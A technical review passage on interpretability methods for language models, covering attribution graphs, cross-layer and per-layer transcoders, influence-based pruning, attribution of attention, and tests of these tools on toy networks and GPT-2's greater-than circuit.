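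An edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is the amount that $s$ adds to the input of $t$. With $z_s$ for the activity of the source, it is

$$E_{s \to t} = z_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\big)^{\top} J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$$

If the source feature is in layer $\ell_s$ and the target is in layer $\ell_t$, the source writes a decoder vector at each layer from $\ell_s$ through $\ell_t - 1$. The matrix $J$ describes how each vector reaches the target, either unchanged along the residual stream or through frozen attention heads. The target's encoder vector determines how strongly the target responds to each resulting vector. The edge weight is the sum of these responses, multiplied by the source's activation.

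In an example that ignores attention, a source reads layer 3 and writes at layers 3, 4 and 5, and a target reads layer 6 at the same token. If the dot products of the source's three decoder vectors with the target's encoder vector are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, the weight is their sum, 0.6. Multiplying the weight by a source activity of 2 gives an edge of 1.2. The graph shows only this total, so a reader can't tell which layer's write contributed most. If the target were at a later token, the vectors could reach it only through attention heads, each of which would scale them by its frozen attention weight.

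The edges into a feature add up to its value before the threshold. A single backward pass from the target, with gradients blocked at the MLP outputs and the frozen parts, gives all of its incoming edges. Hanna and colleagues describe these edges as exact direct effects, whereas earlier gradient methods estimated such effects. The edges are exact for the local replacement model, but not necessarily for the original MLPs. In the $x^2$ example, the slope of 2 could be computed exactly and still be wrong for the MLP.

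A finished graph can be read roughly as a diagram of the model's reasoning on one prompt. For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph that Ameisen and colleagues computed for this prompt, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each feed features that promote that word's first letter in the right place in the acronym. Those features feed another that promotes "DAG" as the output.

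### Influence and pruning

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so researchers need a measure of which nodes matter. A node with no strong edge to the output can still contribute to it through chains of other nodes.

To account for this, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total going into the same target. The shares going into each node then sum to 1. Let $N$ be the matrix of these shares, with a row for each target and a column for each source. The entries of $N$ cover paths of one step. The entries of $N^2$ cover paths of two steps, with each path counting for the product of its shares, and so on. Adding up paths of every length gives the influence matrix

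$$M = N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The series stops after finitely many terms because no node can feed an earlier one. A node's score is its influence on the output tokens, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose the output takes 0.2 of its input from feature A and 0.8 from feature B, and B takes all of its input from A. With rows and columns in the order A, B, output:

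$$N = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M = N + N^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0.8 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

A's direct share of the output is 0.2. The path through B adds $1 \times 0.8$, which brings A's total influence to 1.0.

Suppose a shorter graph omits B and has one edge from A to the output, with a share of 1.0. A's total influence is again 1.0, so this score is the same for both graphs. But if a researcher removes B and leaves A active, the full graph predicts that the output loses 0.8 of its input, while the shorter one predicts no loss.

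A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can produce the shorter graph even when the model works as the full graph shows, because a feature at A's layer can learn to write B's output.

Influence scores also don't reflect whether contributions cancel. If A adds 1 to the output directly and subtracts 1 through B, removing A doesn't change the output. But the scores use absolute values, so each route gets a share of 0.5 and A's influence is 1.0. Setting negative edges to zero, an alternative that Ameisen and colleagues mention, also gives 1.0.

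They use the scores to prune the graph. By default they keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and edges by a factor of 500. They chose the thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary. For one acronym prompt, a node threshold of 95% left 236 nodes, and 70% left 27.

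Pruning can delete a step. The published pseudocode ranks nodes by influence and keeps them while the running total stays within the threshold. In the three-node graph, A has 1.0 of the total influence of 1.8, or 56%. Adding B would bring the running total to 100%, which is above the default threshold, so pruning removes B. Nobody needs to prune such a small graph, but large graphs have the same bias toward nodes early in a chain, because a node's influence includes everything that passes through its successors.

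A pruned graph is usually still too large to read, so the researchers group similar features by hand into "supernodes". For example, they grouped three features on the word "Digital" that responded to the word in different cases and contexts but all fed the same later nodes. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that worked in every situation they needed.

### Missing steps, suppressed features and errors

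In the Copenhagen graph, a CLT collapsed seven steps into one, and the other steps disappeared into its cross-layer decoders. Some of these steps are probably uninteresting. In many models the magnitude of the residual stream grows exponentially across layers, so anything written early becomes relatively small unless later layers amplify it. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a CLT can absorb all of this amplification into a single feature. But an edge that skips amplification looks the same as one that skips an intermediate result.

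Attribution graphs also omit features that stayed inactive, even when their inactivity explains the output. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, features for familiar people and things suppress features for being unable to answer a question. Suppose one of these "can't answer" features receives +3 from the general form of a question and −4 from a feature for a famous name. Its total input is −1, so it is inactive and has no node. The graph therefore omits both inputs, even though the −4 is why the model answered.

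A researcher who suspects that a particular inactive feature matters can add it to the graph by hand, but finding it among tens of millions is harder. Ameisen and colleagues found such features by comparing pairs of prompts, one about Michael Jordan and one about an invented "Michael Batkin", and looking at features active on either. This requires a hypothesis about what to vary, and part of the appeal of attribution graphs is that researchers can start without one. In a 2025 review by researchers from several laboratories, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues list the same problem as an open question: the graphs help explain why a model did one thing but not why it didn't do another. They also describe the graphs as "execution traces", meaning that a graph can show how a model added 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds any two numbers.

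Error nodes hide computation in a different way. They feed other nodes but have no inputs, so a path traced backwards stops when it reaches one. If the transcoder in the three-node example had no feature for B, an error node would supply B's contribution. The output node would get 0.2 from A and 0.8 from the error node, and A's total influence would fall from 1.0 to 0.2. Because the error term is constant, the local replacement model would predict that removing A reduces the output node's input by only a fifth. In the original model, B depends on A, so removing A would remove all of that input.

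Errors are most common on unusual text. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write malware, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The graph contained features related to refusal where the model began its reply, but the researchers couldn't trace what had activated them. Lindsey and colleagues report in their review that error nodes prevent researchers from tracing important circuits in many cases.

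### Two failures of frozen attention

Attribution graphs freeze attention patterns, so they can show that information moved from one token to another but not why. For example, the word "National" has hardly any influence on the output in the acronym graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly by changing where the model attends.

On some prompts, almost all of the computation is choosing where to attend. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". This behaviour, in which the model finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and repeats what followed it, is called induction. Researchers had worked out a mechanism for it in small attention-only models with two layers. One head marks each token with information about the token before it, so "Sally" is marked as following "Aunt". At the second "Aunt",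 another head attends to the token with that mark and copies it.

The attribution graph for this prompt has strong edges from "Sally" features on the earlier token to features for saying "Sally" and to the output, so it attributes the answer to the presence of "Sally" in the text. The QK circuit matched the two occurrences of "Aunt", but the graph treats the result as a constant. Ameisen and colleagues concede that this is a step back from older methods, which could recover the mechanism.

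The same thing happened with a multiple-choice question. Asked in what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, the model answered B. The main path in the graph starts at a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", and another path runs directly from the letter "B" itself. The graph contains nothing about how the model identified 1945 as the correct year.

The researchers then found three features that appeared to mark the correct option in multiple-choice questions, and interventions indicated that these features were crucial. From this, they guessed that the model copies the letter "B" to the token "1945", where a "correct answer" feature becomes active, and that an attention head at the end of the prompt attends to the token with that feature and retrieves the letter. They could not check this guess with the graph, because its central step is the head attending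 to that particular token, which the graph does not explain.

Both edges are causal in a limited sense. In the local replacement model, removing the "Sally" features would lower the score for "Sally". But a graph with frozen attention cannot predict whether changing the first "Aunt" to "Uncle" would make the model stop attending to "Sally".

### Attributing attention to features

A few months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover this step. A head's score for a pair of positions, before the conversion into weights, multiplies the stream at one position by the stream at the other. With $x_q$ for the stream at the position doing the looking, $x_k$ for the stream at the position it looks at, and $W_{QK}$ for the head's combined query and key matrices, the score is

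$$x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k$$

If an SAE expresses each stream as a sum of feature directions plus a bias and an error, multiplying out the product gives one term for every pair of components. A query-side feature with strength $z_i$ and direction $v_i$ and a key-side feature with strength $z_j$ and direction $v_j$ contribute $z_i z_j\, v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j$. All the terms, including those that involve a bias or an error, add up to the exact score. The researchers list the terms by size and call the result QK attributions. With 100 active features at each position, one head has 10,000 feature pairs for a single pair of tokens.

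The researchers also need to know which heads carried a given edge. In a graph of transcoder features, two features can be many layers apart, and information can pass between them through many different sequences of heads. At each layer, the information can go through one of the heads or stay in the residual stream. With 12 heads per layer and five layers in between, that gives $13^5$, or about 371,000, possible paths.

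Kamath and colleagues avoid this by going back to ordinary SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. Each edge then splits into a part carried by attention, a part carried by the MLP and a part that passed through the residual stream unchanged. The attention part splits further into one number per head, called a head loading. To explain attention this way, they give up the cross-layer features that had made the original graphs short. They also give up transcoders, which had made the MLP part linear, so that part now depends on gradients that may hold only very close to the prompt being studied.

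On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the new method recovered most of what was missing. At the first "Sally", the relevant heads match features for first names on the query side with features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." on the key side, and carry over the information that the previous token was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", a small set of heads attends to "Sally" because it matches names in general and names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the key side of those heads, the model predicted generic aunts' names instead.

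For the multiple-choice question, QK attributions supported part of the earlier guess. The heads that carry the letter to the answer generally tend to attend to tokens with "correct answer" features, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. In the QK circuit, moving these features to another option changed the model's answer. It is only partly clear how the model computed these features. They draw on features for 1945 as the end of the war and on features from the question, but error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

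Sometimes the same kind of information leads to different outputs because different heads carry it. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the features that decide the answer receive input from fairly similar features on the word "banana". Kamath and colleagues found that one set of heads carried the information when the colour fitted the fruit and another set when it didn't. The combination of colour and fruit determined which heads attended. A graph that adds all heads into one edge can't show which heads carried the information.

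The method explains a token's attention score, but the share of attention the token gets also depends on the scores of other tokens. If "Sally" has a score of 2 and the only other token has a score of 0, "Sally" gets 88% of the attention. If the other token also has a score of 2, "Sally" gets 50%. The attributions for "Sally" are the same in both cases. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores at other positions by hand but have no automatic way to find the ones that matter. They also left out the effect of a token's position in the text, which would matter if several aunts appeared in the story.

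### Replacing attention layers

Another approach is to replace attention layers with sparse features, as transcoders do for MLPs. In *Progress on Attention*, an informal update from Anthropic, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained multitoken transcoders, whose features move between tokens along a learned mixture of the model's own heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. This suggests that attention features are spread over several heads, so explaining heads one at a time may miss them. But multitoken transcoders take the model's attention patterns as given, so they don't explain how those patterns arise.

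The team also tried to learn the attention patterns from matched pairs of query and key features. In almost every variation, nearly all of the contribution came from roughly a thousand induction features. They could not reproduce the model's patterns accurately with a reasonable number of active features of the simplest kind. Jermyn and colleagues considered why models attend where they do to be the main remaining question.

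*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes further with Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), which replaces a whole attention layer with a much larger set of simple heads, only a few of which are active at a time. According to the developers' documentation, OpenMOSS's *Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa)*, each head reads one direction from the residual stream and writes one direction back. Groups of heads share a set of query and key matrices, which Lorsa uses to compute its own attention patterns.

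OpenMOSS has combined Lorsa with transcoders into what it calls a complete replacement model. The public platform Neuronpedia has offered such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, since April 2026 (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*). For each Lorsa node, the user can see which query and key features contributed most to where it attended. This fills the gap in the graph, but with a second approximation, because Lorsa learns its own query and key matrices, which OpenMOSS recommends starting from the original model's attention weights. An explanation of why a Lorsa head attended to "Sally" therefore applies to the replacement model. Only an intervention on the original heads could confirm that they attended for the same reason.

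Other researchers analyse the original heads without building a full graph. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for low-dimensional signals that earlier components write into tokens and that cause a later head to attend to those tokens. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) divides a head's scores among a few identified features and reports how much of each score those features don't explain. Without that remainder, readers could mistake a list of plausible feature pairs for a complete account.

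The work would be easier if models used less attention. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) further trained GPT-2 to use sparse attention patterns. Accounting for 90% of the attribution between features then took, on average, 16.1 times fewer pairs of query and key positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than in ordinary GPT-2. In one example, five heads were enough, compared with more than forty in the ordinary model. However, the simpler explanation applies to the retrained model, and the original may still spread the same computation over forty heads.

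Attention attribution is not yet standard in attribution graphs. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still describe circuit tracing as replacing a model's MLPs with CLTs while keeping its attention. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), from the same month, builds its graphs from tokens, CLT features, error nodes and an output token, with no attention nodes.

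## Tests on networks whose mechanism is known

For most behaviours of a large language model, researchers can't check an attribution graph against the true steps, because nobody knows those steps independently. They have therefore tested transcoders on networks small enough that they know every step, and on one behaviour of GPT-2 small for which earlier work had identified the main components.

### A feature for one memorised input

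A transcoder can get the mechanism wrong even when it covers only one layer. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal research note, trained transcoders to imitate a network that takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. For each number $x_i$, the network needs two ReLU neurons:

$$|x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

If $x_i$ is −0.4, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs 0.4. In the training data, each number was either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. Transcoders trained on this data recovered the two neurons for each number almost exactly.

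Olah then added one input that kept recurring, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$. When $p$ made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature that adds the following to the output:

$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

The product $p \cdot x$ is the sum of the first three numbers, and the threshold $b$ keeps the feature off unless that sum is high. When the feature is active, it writes to all three of the first outputs. Olah calls it a datapoint feature. The features for the three individual numbers also shifted so that they stayed off on $p$. The transcoder had memorised $p$, although the network processes $p$ like any other input.

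The transcoder's output on $p$ does not reveal this. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and $b$ is 2. On $p$ the sum is 3, so the feature has value 1 and writes (1, 1, 1), which is correct. If the third number is lowered to 0.9, the network returns (1, 1, 0.9), but the datapoint feature falls to 0.9 and the transcoder returns (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), as long as the other features stay off. An attribution graph for $p$ would show all three inputs feeding one feature that feeds all three outputs, although each input in the network affects only its own output.

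A transcoder can memorise an input that the network itself has not memorised only if the input recurs in the transcoder's training data and training penalises active features. Memorising the input then reduces the penalty, because one active feature replaces three. When Olah varied how often the input recurred and the strength of the penalty, the amount of memorisation depended on the product of the two.

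Text from the internet repeats many passages, so transcoders for language models probably meet the first condition, and they meet the second by design. But language models also memorise some passages, and a datapoint feature describes those correctly, so finding one in a dictionary doesn't show that the dictionary is wrong. To find out, a researcher would have to change part of the passage and check whether the model and the transcoder respond alike. Olah applied a version of this idea by training the transcoder to match the network's response to small changes as well, which removed most of the memorisation in this example.

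### A two-step circuit rewritten as one step

A datapoint feature misdescribes what happens inside a layer. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can also leave out a whole layer's work, as Lange and colleagues (2026) showed in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*. They built a network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. Each input is +1 for true or −1 for false. The network has two MLP layers and a residual stream, and they set its weights by hand. Layer 0 computes four intermediate values:

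$$e = \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \qquad f = \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1)$$

$$g = \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \qquad h = \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, either $e$ or $f$ is 1. If they are equal, both are 0. The values $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$. Layer 1 then has a single neuron:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

When $a = 1$, $b = -1$, $c = -1$ and $d = 1$, $e$ is $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$ and $h$ is also 1, while $f$ and $g$ receive −3 and stay at 0. Layer 1 then computes $i = 1 + 0 + 0 + 1 - 1 = 1$, so the answer is true. If $d$ changes to −1, both $h$ and $i$ fall to 0. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so there is no superposition.

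Lange and colleagues trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, it reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly using only eight features, all in layer 0. The CLT had replaced the two-step computation with a lookup table. Four features responded to the four inputs for which the whole expression is true, and each wrote the correct intermediate values and the final answer at once. The other four each detected that one of the XORs was false and cancelled the corresponding intermediate values.

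They also trained per-layer transcoders (PLTs), which reconstructed the network just as well. In layer 1, the PLT's encoder put weight only on $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and its features were active only when the expression was true. The PLTs therefore recovered both steps.

Lange and colleagues showed that the second MLP depends on the first by cutting the connection between them, which breaks the network. A reader who saw only the CLT might miss this dependence and conclude that the two layers compute the answer in cross-layer superposition, each contributing its part independently. On the traced input, erasing $e$ from the residual stream after layer 0 means that layer 1 receives $0 + 0 + 0 + 1 - 1 = 0$, and the answer changes from 1 to 0. The CLT still predicts 1, because its prediction for layer 1 comes from features that read the original inputs. A PLT reads the stream after the change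 and can respond to it.

### Why the training loss favours the shortcut

The CLT learned the lookup table because of its training loss. Neither the reconstruction term nor the sparsity term depends on whether the dictionary preserves intermediate steps, so if two dictionaries reconstruct equally well, training favors the one with the lower sparsity penalty.

The usual CLT penalty uses the length of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors, so it favors features that write to many layers, a bias Lindsey and colleagues had avoided in their basic crosscoder. A feature that writes with length 1 to each of four layers counts as 2, while four single-layer features of length 1 count as 4 in total.

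The reduction in penalty grows with each layer a feature writes to. For a feature that already writes to four layers, a fifth raises the joint length from 2 to about 2.24, whereas a new feature for that layer would add 1. The tanh in the penalty increases the difference because it levels off for long vectors. With an activity of 1 and a scaling constant of 1, the penalty is $\tanh 2 \approx 0.96$ for the wide feature and $4 \tanh 1 \approx 3.05$ for the four narrow ones.

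The CLT can learn a lookup table instead of the true intermediate steps, even though a shallow network often needs many more units than a deep one to compute the same thing. Lange and colleagues argue that the CLT needs early features anyway to reconstruct the early layers, and once such a feature is active, letting it write to later layers as well adds little to the penalty. The larger dictionary that a lookup table needs also adds little to the penalty if most of its features are off on any given input.

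Top-k training removes the penalty but keeps the incentive. *Cross-Layer TopK* fixes the number of active features per token and chooses the highest-scoring features from any layer. A feature's score is its activity multiplied by the same joint length, so a feature that writes to more layers is more likely to be chosen. In a CLT for the 36-layer Qwen3-8B, the average was 10 active features per layer. Layer 3 had 13.8, although early layers were among the easiest to reconstruct, and the last layer had 0.9. The paper links the extra early features to the incentive described by Lange and colleagues, who also found more active features in the early layers of a CLT trained on GPT-2 small. A concept that persists from layer 3 onwards would produce the same pattern without any skipped steps, so the allocation alone cannot show how much of the pattern comes from shortcuts.

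### Does matching every layer preserve the steps?

Olah gives a reason to think that a transcoder's mechanism cannot differ much from the model's. Two sorting programs may return the same list after rearranging it in quite different ways, but if they also have to hold the same list in memory after every step, they are probably the same program. Similarly, a transcoder has to predict the output of each layer using only one nonlinear step of its own, which leaves little room for a different mechanism.

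This argument is reasonable for PLTs, though it has limits. In Olah's own example, the datapoint feature matches its layer's output but produces it by the wrong mechanism. But such errors stay within a layer, because the next PLT has to start from the state that the model's next layer reads.

A CLT's features also have to match every layer's output, but they don't have to compute each state from the previous one. The equivalent sorting program would work out all the later memory states at once from the unsorted list, then display each one at the right step. It would pass a check of the memory after every step. Likewise, the CLT for the Boolean network correctly predicted the outputs of both layer 0 and layer 1 from the inputs to layer 0.

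Even a PLT does not have to use the intermediate values, because the residual stream also carries the original inputs forward. The PLT for layer 1 could have read $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ directly and learned its own lookup table for $i$, although in this experiment it read the intermediate values. A PLT's design does guarantee that it explains layer 1's output with a feature at layer 1, so a reader can at least see that layer 1 computes something.

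### Objections to the Boolean test

The network has only 16 possible inputs, so a dictionary can store all the answers. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that this may not carry over to language models, where lookup tables could become so large that a dictionary would have to learn reusable intermediate steps instead. A table with one feature for each input in which every pair differs needs four features for two pairs and $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ for ten. The two-step method needs only 20 intermediate neurons and one final neuron for ten pairs. A dictionary might still use the table for the most common cases and the intermediate steps for the rest.

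In an online discussion, one reader asked for inputs on which the CLT's output differs sharply from the network's. Numbers other than +1 and −1 would be easy to try, and the PLTs could be tested the same way. The reader thought unfaithfulness mattered only if it led to wrong predictions about behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Lange agreed that the test would be interesting but considered faithfulness the stronger requirement. For example, two models could give the same correct answer for every multiplication but use different circuits, one adding repeatedly and the other following the method taught in school.

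The Boolean network itself turns out to be an example of this. Let $u = a - b$ and $v = c - d$. The network's two steps amount to

$$i = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(|u| - 1) + \text{ReLU}(|v| - 1) - 1\big)$$

A one-step substitute can use four features, one for each input that makes the expression true:

$$i' = \text{ReLU}(u + v - 3) + \text{ReLU}(u - v - 3) + \text{ReLU}(-u + v - 3) + \text{ReLU}(-u - v - 3)$$

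When $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ lie between −1 and 1, $|u|$ and $|v|$ are at most 2, and the two formulas agree. Both give $\text{ReLU}(|u| + |v| - 3)$ if $|u|$ and $|v|$ are both at least 1, and 0 otherwise. For example, both give 0.5 when $a = 1$, $b = -0.5$, $c = 1$ and $d = -1$. The formulas differ for some larger inputs, such as $u = 3$ and $v = 0.5$, where $i = 1$ but $i' = 0.5$.

Lange and colleagues' CLT learned its weights from binary inputs and could fail where this formula succeeds. But the formula shows that a one-step explanation can pass every test on inputs between −1 and 1 and still misstate how the network works, an error that erasing $e$ reveals.

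Another reader thought that a perfect one-layer CLT might be faithful enough, and asked whether it mattered that the real circuit had two steps. Lange replied that no one-layer description of a two-step circuit can be faithful, because a CLT is meant to show researchers how the model solved the task, and perfect reconstruction doesn't do that.

Much of this disagreement is about what the explanation is for. The one-step version is enough for predicting the network's answers on ordinary inputs, but it will mislead someone who wants to monitor $e$, edit it, or find out whether the network computes it. Lange and colleagues have the last use in mind. They want to tell whether a language model works through a problem or recalls a memorised answer, and they describe a software-licence prompt on which the two kinds of transcoder lead to different conclusions about this. The Boolean test shows that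 a CLT can omit a real step even when its reconstruction is perfect, and that the standard penalty can push it to do so. The test does not estimate how often this happens in a language model.

### The greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small

The closest thing to a known mechanism in a language model comes from work that predates the use of transcoders. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) prompted GPT-2 small with unfinished sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". A sensible continuation is a number above 32. They scored the model by subtracting the total probability of all other years from the total probability of later years, and the average score was 81.7%.

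They used path patching to find the components responsible. The replacement values came from the same sentences with a start year ending in 01, which almost any continuation exceeds. In the circuit they found, attention heads in layers 5 to 9 attend to the start year and carry it to the end of the sentence. The MLPs in layers 8 to 11 then raise the probability of later years. MLPs 9 and 10 do this most directly, and MLP 11 does so mainly for roughly the first 50 years after the start year.

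Hanna and colleagues checked the circuit by giving the real start year only to the connections in it, while the rest of the model received the 01 version. The score was 72.7%, close to that of the full model. When they gave the 01 version to the circuit's connections and the real year to the rest, the score fell to −36.6%. These results are strong, but they don't provide a complete list of steps like the one for the Boolean network, because the circuit consists of whole heads and MLPs and doesn't account for all of the model's performance. The MLPs also depend heavily on one another, with MLP 11 getting most of its relevant input from the three before it. A cross-layer dictionary could skip steps in this chain.

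Dunefsky and colleagues tested per-layer transcoders on this behaviour, focusing on MLP 10. Tracing back from the output on one prompt, they found important MLP 10 features that received their input through head 1 of layer 9, in agreement with the earlier circuit. They then ran 100 prompts with different start years and picked out the MLP 10 features that varied most. Using only the weights, they identified the features in the first MLP most strongly connected to these through the same head. Two-digit numbers were among the tokens that those first-MLP features responded to most. Only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are two-digit numbers, so this agreement is unlikely to be a coincidence.

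They also compared the transcoder's features with the MLP's own neurons by keeping only the $k$ most variable of each and measuring the greater-than score. For $k$ below 24, the features did better. A handful of them recovered most of the model's performance, and the strongest ones had a simple interpretation, responding to start years in a certain range and promoting the years after it. Adding the 24th feature caused a sharp drop in the score. That feature raised all years about equally, and removing it improved the score. The model did not regain its original performance even with the full transcoder in place.

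This is fairly good evidence that the transcoder found relevant features in the right place, but weaker evidence that MLP 10 computes the comparison the way the transcoder does. The test replaced one layer and measured the model's answers, and a different set of year ranges might have produced equally good answers. The test also did not examine how the four late MLPs build on one another.

The interpretability company Goodfire trained a CLT on the same model and reported less clear-cut results in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. The paper starts from the attribution graph for one prompt, with the start year 1711. Many of the graph's features begin at the token "11" and lead to the end of the sentence, as the earlier circuit would suggest. The researchers then selected the features that most influenced the most likely answers and measured which years each one promoted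 across about 100 start years.

The feature with the most influence on the answer "18" is active in ordinary text just before the larger years in a passage full of dates. In the test, it promoted years above 12, and especially those above 60, almost regardless of the start year, so it could promote 62 after 1790. The neurons that Hanna and colleagues had studied depended much more clearly on the start year. Other CLT features were extremely narrow. One contributed only when the start year was from 6 to 14 and promoted answers from 10 to about 30. Another contributed only when the start year was 11, and Goodfire compares it to a special-case lookup. A fairly influential feature even promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

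Several features related to a number's form rather than its size. One promoted even numbers after odd start years and was also active in phrases such as "pros and cons", before the second half of a contrast. Another promoted multiples of five. These features could be real parts of GPT-2's year prediction that earlier work overlooked, or by-products of the dictionary.

The narrow features resemble the lookup table in the Boolean network, but they don't show that the CLT skipped a step. Goodfire took all the features it studied from one prompt's graph, which favours features specific to the year 11, and it acknowledges that combining many prompts might give a cleaner circuit. Its measure also adds up everything a feature writes to later layers and compares the sum with the output tokens. This measures the feature's direct effect on the answer but not its effect through other features, so a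 feature that works mainly by feeding later ones would look odd in isolation. The researchers did not intervene on the chain from MLP 8 to MLP 11, so the experiment doesn't show whether the CLT preserves it.

The PLT and CLT results are hard to compare because Dunefsky and colleagues chose features by their variation over 100 prompts and tested them by ablation, while Goodfire chose them from one prompt and read their effects from the weights. Both methods found features relevant to the task, but neither study settled whether its features interact the way the model's own components do.

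### Several circuits can pass the same tests

Agreement with an earlier circuit is also less conclusive than it looks, because other circuits may pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined this in networks small enough to check every candidate circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed a single XOR. They removed every possible combination of its parts, and in 85 cases the remaining circuit still answered every input correctly.

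They then looked for logic gates, such as AND and OR, that matched the activity of each neuron in a circuit. The 85 circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in total. Most of these were incompatible with one another because they assigned different computations to the same network or put the same computation in different places.

A second search, which used interventions, began with two candidate algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that could represent their intermediate values. To test a match, the researchers patched in those neurons' values from another input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms had matches that passed perfectly, 159 in total. Swapping internal values therefore does not guarantee a unique explanation either, at least when researchers can freely choose which neurons represent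 each step.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Networks that had to compute several gates at once allowed fewer explanations, though the decline levelled off at about four gates. A language model is much larger than these toy networks and has to compute much more at once, so the results don't indicate which effect would dominate. Preferring the simplest explanation did not single out one candidate.

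Méloux and colleagues consider whether this matters. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different basic quantities but make identical predictions, and physicists use both. Several explanations of a network may likewise be acceptable if they only have to predict and control it, but a claim to have found *the* mechanism requires more than prediction and control.

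In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in real language models. They used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and a task in which the model has to repeat a sequence of words it has already seen. They extracted 75 circuits with an automated method, using words from different frequency ranges and repeating each extraction three times with new samples. In the largest model, two circuits from the same frequency range shared on average only 38.5% of the connections that appeared in either.

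These circuits looked different but worked almost interchangeably. Connections that appeared only in the circuits for rare words helped with common words nearly as much. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the frequency ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal values between frequency ranges also had the effect expected if the model used the same computation for all of them. Makou and colleagues conclude that the extraction method had sampled different circuits from a set of equally good ones. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests distinguished the two mechanisms.

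The result also depended on what they tested. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of any component in the circuit, including connections that the circuit leaves out. This raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. A score measured this way supports a claim about which components matter, but it gives little evidence about the connections between them, which are what an attribution graph adds to a list of features.

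Makou and colleagues studied connections between whole heads and MLPs and left open whether circuits made of learned features have the same problem. They do in the Boolean network, where the CLT and the PLTs reconstruct the network equally well but give different circuits. These two circuits predict different answers when $e$ is erased, whereas the Pythia circuits were interchangeable in the tests that Makou and colleagues ran.

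## What reconstruction, weights and graph statistics show

Researchers could check a dictionary against the Boolean network and the greater-than circuit. They have nothing comparable for most language model behaviours, so they measure how well the dictionary reconstructs activations, which layers its weights involve, and what its attribution graphs look like. These measurements can show that information recurs across layers or that a dictionary summarises a model compactly, but they don't test what happens when one step of the computation changes.

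### Crosscoders against separate SAEs

Lindsey and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder on the residual stream of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 SAEs, one per layer. They rescaled the activations so that every layer counted about equally and used the same sparsity coefficient for both methods. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss (reconstruction error plus sparsity penalty).

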